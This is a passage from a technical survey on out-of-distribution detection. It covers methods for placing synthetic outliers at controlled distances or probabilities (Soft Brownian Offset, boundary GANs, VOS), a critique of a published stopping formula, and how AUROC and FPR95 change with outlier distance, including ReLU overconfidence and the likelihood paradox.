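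Filtered noise comes closest to placing outliers at a fixed distance. The generator perturbs each ID point once and keeps the results that lie beyond the margin. It then perturbs only outliers it has already kept, so later ones can lie farther out, and generating a larger set may change where the outliers lie.

Steinbuss and Böhm describe two ways to shift boundary points. The simpler one examines the $k$ nearest neighbours of each ID point $x$ (15 neighbours in a dataset of 1,000 points). It takes the unit vectors that point from the neighbours to $x$ and adds them up to get a vector $v$. If at least 90% of the unit vectors lie within 90° of $v$, the neighbours are nearly all on one side and $x$ counts as a boundary point. The outlier is then

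$$x + s\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $s$ is the mean distance between boundary points and their neighbours. Because $s$ comes from the data, nobody has to choose a distance. The generator doesn't check the result, however, so a point pushed off one cluster can land in another.

### Soft Brownian Offset

These rules work poorly on raw images, where added noise mostly gives a noisy version of the same picture. Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*, instead set the distance in a compressed representation of the data. Their method, Soft Brownian Offset, has five steps:

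1. Train an autoencoder on the ID data and encode every training input. The resulting vectors are called latent codes, and the space they occupy is the latent space.
2. Pick one of the codes at random and call it $y$.
3. Move $y$ by a random step, whose size depends on the offset distance $d^+$.
4. Measure $d^*$, the distance from $y$ to the nearest training code. If $d^*$ is at least $d^-$, the chosen distance, stop. Otherwise, either stop early, with a probability that depends on the softness $\sigma$, or go back to step 3.
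5. Decode the final $y$ into an image, a time series or whatever the data consist of.

The step in the published algorithm is

$$y \leftarrow y + d^+\left(\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert} + n\right)$$

where $s$ and $n$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The first term in the brackets has length 1 and a random direction, and the second adds noise. So $d^+$ is a scale and not the exact length of a step. In $D$ dimensions the root-mean-square step is $d^+\sqrt{1+D}$, which is $1.7\,d^+$ for $D=2$ and $4.6\,d^+$ for $D=20$.

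In a two-dimensional example, the training codes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $d^-=1$ and $d^+=0.5$, and the walk starts at (1, 0).

| Random step | New position | Nearest training code | $d^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | (1.3, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.67 |
| (−0.6, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.58 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (1.3, 1.1) | (1, 0) | 1.14 |

The second step brings the point back towards the data, and the third takes it 0.14 past $d^-$. Smaller steps overshoot less but take longer. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so halving $d^+$ roughly quadruples the number of steps needed.

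Hard Brownian Offset is the same method with $\sigma = 0$. It never stops early, so $d^-$ is a guaranteed minimum distance in latent space. With more softness, some points stop closer to the data and can end up in narrow gaps within it.

Gaussian Hyperspheric Offset, the baseline, involves no walk and never looks at individual codes. It draws points from

$$\gamma(\mu,\sigma) = \mu\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert} + \sigma n$$

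which is a fuzzy shell of radius about $\mu$ around the centre of the data. The shell suits a single round cloud. Möller and colleagues show the difference on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The hyperspheric method can only draw a ring around both moons, while the Brownian methods follow their outlines and also reach into the space between them.

### The printed stopping rule

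The paper gives the early-stopping probability as

$$\rho = \left(1+\exp\frac{d^*+d^-}{\sigma\, d^-\kappa}\right)^{-1}$$

and recommends $\kappa = 7$ so that $\rho$ is close to 1 at $d^*=0$. The formula does not do this. With $\sigma=1$ and $d^*=0$ the exponent is 1/7, which gives $\rho = 0.46$. At $d^*=d^-$ it is still 0.43, so the probability hardly depends on the distance. No positive value of $\kappa$ would help, because the exponent is then always positive and $\rho$ stays below 0.5.

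A value near 1 would also have the wrong effect. The published algorithm stops when a random number between 0 and 1 is less than $\rho$, so it would end most walks right beside the data. Since Möller and colleagues call $\rho$ a "rejection likelihood", they may have meant the probability of rejecting the current position and walking on. One formula that fits this reading is

$$\rho = \left(1+\exp\frac{\kappa\,(d^*-d^-)}{\sigma\, d^-}\right)^{-1}$$

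With $\sigma=1$, the chance of walking on is then 0.999 at distance zero and 0.5 at $d^-$. This is a guess at the intended rule. The documentation for the authors' software package, Soft Brownian Offset, shows how to set the softness but gives no formula for it.

The difference is large in practice. In the run above, the printed formula would give the walk a 44% chance of ending at each of the first two new positions, so only 31% of such walks would reach the third. With the reconstructed formula, the chances are 9% and 5%, and 86% would reach it. When using soft stopping, it is therefore safer to plot the distances of the finished outliers than to rely on $d^-$.

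### Sine waves, digits and cyclists

Möller and colleagues tested their generators on three kinds of data. The first was 2,000 noisy sine waves with random frequencies. Because the waves were synthetic, they could also make known outliers by drawing from the tails of the same process. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training pushes the latent codes towards a standard Gaussian, and generated 2,000 outliers with each method. The hyperspheric method used $\mu=9$ and $\sigma=0.8$. Both Brownian methods used $d^-=d^+=2$, with a softness of 0 for the hard variant and 1 for the soft one.

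A detector trained on the synthetic outliers did nearly as well as one trained on the known outliers. Over 100 runs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 1% lower with either Brownian method and 2% lower with the hyperspheric one.

The paper also measures how far apart the sets of waves are after decoding. It compares pairs of waves by dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line them up. It then computes the average distance between two sets under the best matching of their waves, and scales the distances so that the largest is 1.

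| Set of outliers | Distance from ID data | Distance from known outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Known outliers | 0.375 | 0 |
| Hyperspheric | 0.818 | 0.976 |
| Hard Brownian | 0.761 | 0.948 |
| Soft Brownian | 0.835 | 1.000 |

Möller and colleagues consider the soft method the most promising because its outliers are the farthest from everything else. But the method is supposed to produce outliers close to the ID data, and its outliers are more than twice as far from that data as the known outliers are. They are also farther from the known outliers than from the ID data, so they represent the known outliers poorly, even though they were useful for training.

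The soft and hard sets are only 0.026 apart, possibly because the published algorithm takes such long steps. The encoder's last layer has 20 units. If the latent space has 20 dimensions, a typical step with $d^+=2$ has a length of about 9, so nearly every walk would exceed $d^-=2$ immediately and softness would have almost no effect. The soft set is 0.074 farther from the ID data than the hard set, but this difference is probably not meaningful. With an ordinary distance, it could not exceed the 0.026 between the two sets. Dynamic time warping allows it because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

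For the image test, Möller and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with synthetic outliers as auxiliary outliers. They then measured how well each classifier's uncertainty separated the digits from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in various fonts. The mean AUROC over five runs was 0.9685 with no auxiliary outliers, 0.9843 with the soft method, 0.9888 with the hyperspheric method and 0.9908 with the hard method. Synthetic outliers clearly helped, but the soft method had no advantage over the hard one. The hyperspheric method's simple shell did about as well as the hard method's Brownian walk, since the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs. These scores all come from tests on NotMNIST letters, so they don't measure how well a detector would identify the synthetic outliers themselves.

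The cyclist experiment is the only one of the three that varies $d^-$. Two cameras at a research intersection recorded 1,032 paths of cyclists' heads. Möller and colleagues trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on 715 of them, using five-second segments of 250 positions as inputs. They then generated outliers with $d^+=0.1$, a softness of 0.5 and $d^-$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At 0.1 and 0.5 the paths looked unusual but realistic. At 1 they differed sharply from the real ones, and some were probably impossible, such as a path through a building. This was a judgement by eye, and no detector was scored at the three distances.

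These paths also suggest that the experiment did not use the printed stopping formula. With $d^-=1$, that formula would end about 80% of walks within three steps. A typical step here is about 0.17 long, so most of the outliers would have stayed within about 0.3 of their starting points. The paths at $d^-=1$ should then have looked much like the others.

### What the distance means

A distance is meaningful only if the space and scale are specified. In pixel space, distance often has little to do with what an image shows. Brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11.1 without adding anything to the scene. Painting a white 6-by-6 square on a black background moves the image only 10.4, although the square could be a new object.

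Distance in feature space reflects what the network has learned to distinguish, which is usually closer to what matters for the task. But a different network, or the same one after more training, can put the same two images at a different distance, so a result such as "AUROC falls below 0.8 at distance 3" cannot be compared across networks without a common scale.

The spacing of the ID data provides one. Set some ID inputs aside, measure how far each lies from its nearest training point, and take the median $m$. The relative distance of an outlier is then

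$$r = \frac{d^*}{m}$$

An outlier at $r=1$ is no farther from the training data than a typical new ID input. An absolute distance can easily mislead. In the two-dimensional run above, the three training codes are 1 or 1.4 apart, so an "outlier" at 1.14 is about as far from the codes as they are from one another.

A single value of $m$ is still too crude if one class is tightly packed and another is spread out, because the same $d^-$ can put an outlier well outside the first class but among ordinary members of the second. The neighbour balls in the survey's catalogue avoid this by giving each ID point its own radius. Dividing by a separate $m$ for each class is simpler.

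Scaling matters even more in high dimensions, where the nearest sample is almost as far away as the farthest. For example, the distances from one standard Gaussian sample to 2,000 others typically range from about 0.04 to more than 4 in two dimensions, but from about 75 to 81 in 3,072 dimensions.

This can make an outlier look closer to the data than a new ID input. Moving one of those 2,000 points by 20 in a random direction raises its distance from the mean from about 55 to 59, which is about five standard deviations above what is typical for this distribution. But the moved point is only 20 from its nearest training point, the one it started from, while a new ID sample is about 75 from its own. A detector that scores inputs by their single nearest neighbour would rank almost all such outliers below the ID data, for an AUROC near 0. With the 50th neighbour, the scores are about 79 for the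 outlier and 77 for the ID sample, and the AUROC is near 1. A move of 20 is short here, since $r$ is only about 0.27. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than this Gaussian, so the effect on them should be weaker.

A large $d^-$ causes the opposite problem. If $d^-$ exceeds the nearest-neighbour distance of 95% of new ID inputs, a detector that scores inputs by their distance to the nearest training point in the latent space used for placement has an FPR95 of zero. Hard Brownian Offset then works like the classifier filter in the previous section. A fair comparison should place outliers in a space where none of the detectors measures distance.

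### From a latent distance to a finished input

For images and other decoded data, the distance set in latent space also has to survive the decoder. Write $g$ for the decoder and $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives at the code $z$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\lVert g(z+\delta)-g(z)\rVert \approx \lVert J\delta\rVert$$

and $J$ can stretch one direction while it shrinks another. A decoder that turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(10z_1,\ 0.1z_2)$ turns a latent step of 1 into a change of 10 or of 0.1, depending on the direction. The hard variant's guarantee therefore applies only to the codes. Two codes that are far apart can decode to almost the same picture, and an outlier's code may lie in a region where the decoder had no training data. Möller and colleagues name models that better preserve similarity between the two spaces as a subject for future work.

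The decoder also limits which outliers are possible. In the cyclist experiment it turns two numbers into 250 positions, so all its paths lie on a two-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space. No value of $d^-$ produces the path of a cyclist whose head jitters at random, because that path would leave the surface. This puts detectors based on reconstruction error at a disadvantage. Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs every outlier it decodes. A non-linear one may reconstruct its own outliers nearly as well. A low AUROC for a reconstruction detector could therefore be caused by the generator.

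Some later software avoids the decoder. *Out-of-Distribution*, part of the documentation for the data-analysis library CaTaBra, describes a detector based on Soft Brownian Offset. By default, it compresses the data with principal component analysis, a linear method, and trains a random forest to separate the compressed ID data from outliers generated in the same space. Its default settings are $d^-=0.2$, $d^+=0.01$ and no softness. The distance is exact in the compressed space because the outliers are not decoded, but the classifier cannot detect an anomaly that the compression removes.

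Other generators control distance less directly. *Model Architecture Adaption for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) widens the distribution from which a VAE draws each code by an amount $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the decoded samples are ID, and larger values give samples that are more out-of-distribution on average. But widening sets no minimum distance, so some draws stay close to the original code at any $\beta$. In two dimensions, for example, 39% of the draws from a round Gaussian fall within one standard deviation of its centre, however wide it is.

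*GOOD* (2025) steers a diffusion model away from the in-distribution data while the model generates an image. Two parameters set the size of the steering steps, and the method draws equally from 25 combinations of them to get outliers with different degrees of abnormality.

*Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) describes the general scheme of choosing latent points outside the ID region and then turning them into inputs with a fixed generator. It scales every latent point to length 1, so the distance between any two ranges from 0 to 2. However, distance in latent space guarantees nothing about the finished input. Some of the chosen points may also lie inside the ID region before decoding, because the definition requires only that most of them fall outside it.

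Researchers can check the placement by passing each finished outlier through a network that was not used to generate it and measuring $r$ again in that network's feature space. If outliers placed at $r=2$ measure anywhere from 0.5 to 6, researchers should sort them by the measured value before plotting detector scores against distance. Those near or below 1 are the first to inspect for ID contamination.

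## How detector scores change with distance

An outlier's distance from the ID data affects AUROC and FPR95 only through its detector score. AUROC is the outliers' average percentile among the ID scores, so if farther outliers get higher scores, AUROC rises with distance until every outlier scores higher than every ID input. How fast it rises depends on the detector, and some detectors give lower scores to very distant inputs, which makes AUROC fall.

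### A Gaussian example

Suppose the ID scores follow a standard Gaussian, $N(0,1)$, and the outlier scores follow $N(\delta,1)$, so that $\delta$ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. An outlier with score $s$ outscores a share $\Phi(s)$ of the ID inputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The average of $\Phi(s)$ over all outliers is the probability that a random outlier score minus a random ID score is positive. That difference is Gaussian with mean $\delta$ and variance 2, so

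$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645-\delta)$$

The second formula holds because 95% of the ID scores lie below 1.645.

| $\delta$ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% |

AUROC rises fastest at $\delta=0$, where the two groups overlap completely and a small shift reverses the order of many pairs. FPR95 changes only when outliers cross the threshold. Few outliers are near it at $\delta=0$, and FPR95 falls fastest at $\delta=1.645$, where the mean outlier score equals the threshold. Between $\delta=0$ and 0.5, AUROC makes 28% of its total improvement from $\delta=0$ to a perfect score, while FPR95 makes only 8%. Between $\delta=2$ and 3, AUROC makes 12% and FPR95 makes 29%. AUROC is therefore more sensitive for outliers that a detector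 barely separates from the ID data, and FPR95 is more sensitive for those it separates fairly well. Beyond $\delta=4$, both metrics are close to perfect and change little.

The two metrics can also disagree if outlier scores are more spread out than ID scores. When the outlier scores have a standard deviation of 3 and $\delta=2$, AUROC is 0.74 and FPR95 is 45%. Compared with the row for $\delta=1$, AUROC is slightly worse, but FPR95 is 29 percentage points better.

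### When the mixture decides the winner

Most test sets contain outliers at several distances. If a share $p$ of them is near and the rest are far, the averaging identity gives

$$\text{AUROC} = p\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{near}} + (1-p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{far}}$$

FPR95 averages in the same way, because its threshold depends only on the ID data.

If detector A has an AUROC of 0.80 on near outliers and 0.95 on far ones, while B has 0.70 and 0.99, their ranking depends on the fraction $p$ of outliers that are near. A's combined AUROC is $0.95-0.15p$ and B's is $0.99-0.29p$, so A scores higher only if $p$ is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. B would rank first on a benchmark with 20% near outliers, and A would rank first on one with 40%.

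A and B swap ranks at a different mixture under FPR95. If the scores follow the Gaussian example, A's AUROCs correspond to FPR95s of 68% on near outliers and 25% on far ones, and B's to 82% and 5%. A then has the lower FPR95 only if more than 58% of the outliers are near. With an even mixture, A has the better AUROC (0.875 against 0.845), but B has the better FPR95 (43% against 46%). Both rankings are correct, but they depend on the mixture, so a report that gives either one without it is incomplete.

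### Two measured sweeps

de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, measured a detector at three ranges of distance. Their model does inverse design: an engineer specifies a target performance, and the model generates a design that should achieve it. It will also generate a design for an impossible target, so it needs a detector. The model turns random noise and the target into a design plus some extra coordinates that should all end at zero. The detector score, which they call Zero-Deviation, is the squared length of those extra coordinates.

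De Campos and colleagues used the targets as outliers. They rescaled each performance measure to run from 0 to 1 over the training data, laid a grid from −0.1 to 1.1 on each axis, and measured the Euclidean distance from each grid point to the nearest training example. They then selected targets from three ranges of that distance. The table gives the AUROC for a gas-turbine combustor, for airfoils, and for a mathematical test function with 12 to 100 design parameters.

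| Task | 0.02–0.08 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.15–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 0.773 | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| Airfoil | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Function, 12 parameters | 0.823 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Function, 24 parameters | 0.739 | 0.838 | 0.969 |
| Function, 50 parameters | 0.790 | 0.851 | 0.978 |
| Function, 100 parameters | 0.731 | 0.861 | 0.980 |

AUROC rises with distance in all six rows. In the Gaussian example, the gas-turbine scores would correspond to $\delta$ of about 1.1, 1.8 and 3.5, which give FPR95s of about 72%, 42% and 3%. The first two distance ranges overlap, so the difference between their scores probably understates the effect of distance.

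The kind of outlier may change with distance. The grid extends only 0.1 beyond the training data on each axis, so with three performance measures its outermost corner is 0.17 from the corner of the box that encloses the data. Nearly all the targets in the far range must therefore be far away because they fall in gaps in the data, such as combinations of values that no design achieves. Some of the near targets may instead lie just outside the range of one measure.

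The sweep covers only Zero-Deviation, but a separate test on airfoils compares it with other detectors on several kinds of outlier. One of these detectors, ensemble variance, scores a target by how much five separately trained models disagree about the resulting design. In the near range it was the worst of four detectors, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.96 for Zero-Deviation. On targets with negative drag, which is physically impossible, it was the best, at 0.999 against 0.996. The ranking therefore reverses, but in a mixture of these two kinds, Zero-Deviation has the higher AUROC once about 3% of the outliers are near. De Campos and colleagues also tested targets whose lift and drag were each within the normal range but impossible together. Ensemble variance scored 0.826 on these, and Zero-Deviation scored 0.988.

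The second sweep comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a robot from a fixed log of earlier behaviour. The program may overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, so in *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a detector for them. The detector adds noise to an action, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on the log, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. To test it, they took 5,000 logged actions, each paired with the robot's state at the time, and made one outlier from each by adding Gaussian noise to the action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the ID errors.

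| Noise scale | AUROC | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9637 | 41.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.9980 | 3.4% |
| 5.0 | 1.0000 | 0% |

From the first row to the second, AUROC rises by only 0.034, while the share of missed outliers falls by 38 percentage points. The Gaussian example predicts this drop well. Given only the two AUROCs and the measured false-alarm rate of 0.86%, it predicts that 44% of the outliers will be missed in the first row and 5% in the second. By the averaging identity, the outliers missed at the smallest scale still outscored 91% to 93% of the ID actions on average. They therefore raised the AUROC almost as much as the detected outliers did, but scored too low to cross such a strict threshold. At the usual 95% threshold, the Gaussian example predicts that only about 19% of the outliers at the smallest scale would be missed.

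The noise scale controls the distance only loosely. Some mildly perturbed actions may be ones the logged controller could also have taken, which would make them ID contamination. Each component of an action in these simulated robots must lie between −1 and 1, so noise of scale 5 puts nearly every action out of range unless something clips it. A simple range check would also catch those actions.

### Classifiers that grow more confident far away

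In both sweeps, farther outliers were easier to detect. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if an input moves far enough away, a classifier's confidence becomes high, which makes the outlier harder to detect from confidence. Their theorem applies to networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$.

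The proof has three steps. First, such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Second, take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray eventually stays in a single region for good. Third, the logits in that last region are

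$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in that region.

For example, suppose the logits of two classes are $2\alpha+1$ and $\alpha+3$.

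| $\alpha$ | Logits | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 11, 8 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 21, 13 | 0.9997 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is lowest at $\alpha=2$, where the detector rates the input most likely to be an outlier. By $\alpha=10$, the probability of the first class is unusually high, and the detector would accept the input as in-distribution.

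Along the same ray, the energy score also falls without limit because the largest logit keeps growing, but it would rise if every logit were falling. The network's features are linear in $\alpha$ as well, so the Mahalanobis score normally grows with $\alpha^2$. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on the direction of the feature vector, which approaches a limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the score levels off. A sweep along this ray could therefore show one detector improving, another reaching a plateau and a third failing.

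Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of uniform noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the scaled images are not valid and the theorem does not apply directly to real images. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, each classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns 88% of the values pure white, so the clipped test is close to a test on blank images.

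Valid noise images can also reverse the expected order, although less dramatically. Hein and colleagues made the noise by blurring random or shuffled pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC was 0.827 on noise and 0.856 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it was 0.672 on noise and 0.718 on CIFAR-10. But for the digit classifier, the AUROC was much higher on noise (0.998) than on handwritten letters (0.883). The same type of noise can therefore be easier or harder to detect than nearer outliers, depending on the classifier.

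The proposed remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images. For each noise image, it searches nearby for the version that gets the most confident prediction and trains on that. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on noise rose to 1.000, although the test noise was generated in the same way as the training noise. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, which are much nearer to the training data, its AUROC stayed almost the same, at 0.852. The theorem's limit also still applies after ACET. The median factor by which an input must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

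A radial basis function network can avoid the problem. Each unit's output shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from one training point, so all logits approach zero and every class ends up with the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved this and gave a distance at which it takes effect, but left open how to get a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks. One later approach keeps the ReLU network but replaces the confidence score with one based on a probability density fitted to the network's features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to interventions, uses a theorem that gives conditions under which this density falls to zero along almost every ray, so the model assigns little evidence to its predictions far away.

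*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the original result to classifiers that predict a patient's future diagnosis, where "far" means far ahead in time. Overconfidence is a practical concern there because the predictions reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the available data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many current networks use. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but in the paper's measurements a whole GELU network diverged on both sides. One likely reason is that units with weights of opposite sign grow on opposite sides, so some are active on each.

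### Likelihood models that prefer other data

Detectors based on probability density can fail without any extreme inputs, as when a model trained on CIFAR-10 prefers the house numbers in SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this failure by comparing how much the two datasets vary. If both have the same mean, the difference in average log-density is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(H(\Sigma_{\text{out}}-\Sigma_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

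where the $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean. If the log-density curves downwards there, the dataset that varies less gets the higher density. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and 11% to 21% less variance in each colour channel. In the words of Nalisnick and colleagues, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also found that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised the density of both datasets.

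A Gaussian model shows how strong this effect can be. The ID data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the detector uses the exact density. The AUROC is 0.13 if the outliers are ID samples shrunk towards the mean by 2%, and 0.86 if they are stretched away from it by 2%, even though both changes move a given sample by the same distance. With only 10 dimensions, the shrunken outliers would give an AUROC of about 0.48, because the tiny differences in each dimension would add up over far fewer dimensions.

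Detector performance also depends on which dataset is ID and which supplies the outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the failure disappears when SVHN is the ID data and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers. Any symmetric distance between the two datasets is the same in both tests, so it cannot predict which one will fail. Performance also varies between outlier datasets. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the flow model Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, was far below chance on SVHN but had an AUROC of 0.542 on photographs of faces.

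Later work traces much of the problem to simplicity. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and found that smoother, less detailed images usually ranked highest. They also trained Glow on a single image, the one with the lowest density under the fully trained model. The resulting ranking of the test images had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original ranking (1 would mean an identical order). Because the ranking stayed similar after nearly all the training data was removed, it can contain little information about what is in-distribution.

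Several corrections are meant to remove this preference. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists examples including likelihood ratios, which compare the density with that of a second model, and adjustments for an image's complexity. These often improve detection, but Lu and colleagues found that after a correction based on compressed file size, Glow's ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead adds more noise to an input the less it resembles a stored set of ID examples. This restores the expected order even if the model receives only the noise. The information must therefore come from the comparison with the stored examples, and the density model does little more than measure the amount of noise.

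The failure appears to be rare in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow model's density on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of 14 methods. They attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns, which fits the Gaussian calculation above. But their definition of the failure is fairly narrow, since it requires most rival detectors to do better by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the density method scored below chance, but they did not count this as a failure because most of its rivals did too.

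### Reporting a curve

A curve of AUROC against measured distance shows the mixture of outliers and any reversal with distance, both of which a single AUROC hides. Readers can also use the curve to calculate the score for the outliers they expect. For example, the gas-turbine detector has AUROCs of 0.773 for near outliers, 0.903 for medium and 0.993 for far. A mixture of 60% near, 30% medium and 10% far outliers would give 0.834, and reversing the proportions would give 0.944. Readers could not calculate either figure from an overall average of 0.890 alone.

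The single number is still useful for a quick comparison if its mixture of outliers is stated. FPR95 should have its own curve, because FPR95 and AUROC change most at different distances and can favour different detectors. Both curves should extend far enough to show any plateau or fall, and each point needs enough outliers to be reliable. An outlier's percentile lies between 0 and 1, so the contribution of $n$ independent outliers to the AUROC's standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. This bound is 0.05 for 100 outliers and 0.01 for 2,500.

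Different kinds of outlier also need separate curves, even at the same distance. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, pooling equal numbers of shrunken and stretched samples gives the density detector an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50, the same as random guessing, even though it ranks one group mostly above the ID data and the other mostly below it.

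## Placing outliers by probability

A generator can set how improbable an outlier is under the ID distribution, instead of how far it lies from the ID data. It then samples where ID inputs are rare but not absent, such as the outer edge of a class. Unlike plain distance, probability density takes the spread of the data into account.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so every method substitutes something it can compute, and its outliers are improbable only under that substitute. Steinbuss and Böhm point out that anyone who generates outliers also chooses a distribution for them, explicitly or not. Most methods in this section supply auxiliary outliers for training, so their published AUROCs measure how well the trained detector identifies collected outliers, not how hard the synthetic ones are to detect.

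### Boundary GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training data. The four researchers who later proposed the Mahalanobis detector changed the objective so that it would aim for the edge of the data instead. Their paper is Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, and the objective is

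$$\min_G \max_D\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(y\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ contains a classifier's predicted probabilities, $U$ gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ is a weight. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from $U$. With two classes, it is 0 for a 50/50 prediction, about 0.5 for 90/10 and 1.6 for 99/1. The generator therefore lowers its loss by producing samples that the classifier cannot assign to a class. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN objective, which penalises samples that look nothing like the data. Balancing the two goals should place the samples at the low-density edge of the data.

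Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier. The classifier learns the labels of the ID data, and the same KL penalty discourages it from being confident about generated samples. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and scene photographs from the LSUN collection as outliers, this reduced the FPR95 of MSP from 86.0% to 60.9%. With SVHN as the ID data, the FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 1.1%. However, Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$ and other settings using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, so the test outliers were not entirely new to the method.

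In a demonstration on two Gaussian clusters, the generated points lined up along the clusters' edges, but on MNIST, some of the generated images still looked like digits.

*Analysis of Confident-classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) objects that the cluster demonstration was circular. Lee and colleagues had trained its classifier on outliers from around the clusters, so the classifier's confidence marked the edge before the generator started. When Vernekar and colleagues trained everything together from the beginning, the samples came close to the data but covered only part of the edge, even after a lot of tuning. The objective doesn't require the generator to cover all of it. A test set with the same gap would miss any weakness a detector has in the uncovered part.

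Their other objection concerns the classifier. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, a ReLU network's confidence usually rises towards 1 far from the data, and a penalty that applies only near the edge does nothing to prevent this. In a two-dimensional test, a classifier trained on outliers around the edge was highly confident about many points farther out. Giving the classifier an extra "reject" class for outliers solved the problem in that test, although Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that it always would. (Whether training outliers should be near or far is a wider dispute.)

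### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

GANs are hard to train on whole images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, therefore place outliers in the classifier's feature space, which has far fewer dimensions. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, as the Mahalanobis detector does. It draws vectors from each Gaussian and keeps those in the tail:

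$$v \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad \text{keep } v \text{ if } \mathcal N(v;\mu_k,\Sigma) < \epsilon$$

The classifier's last layer turns each kept vector into logits, as it would for a real image. An extra loss term then trains the network to give these vectors high energy and ID inputs low energy.

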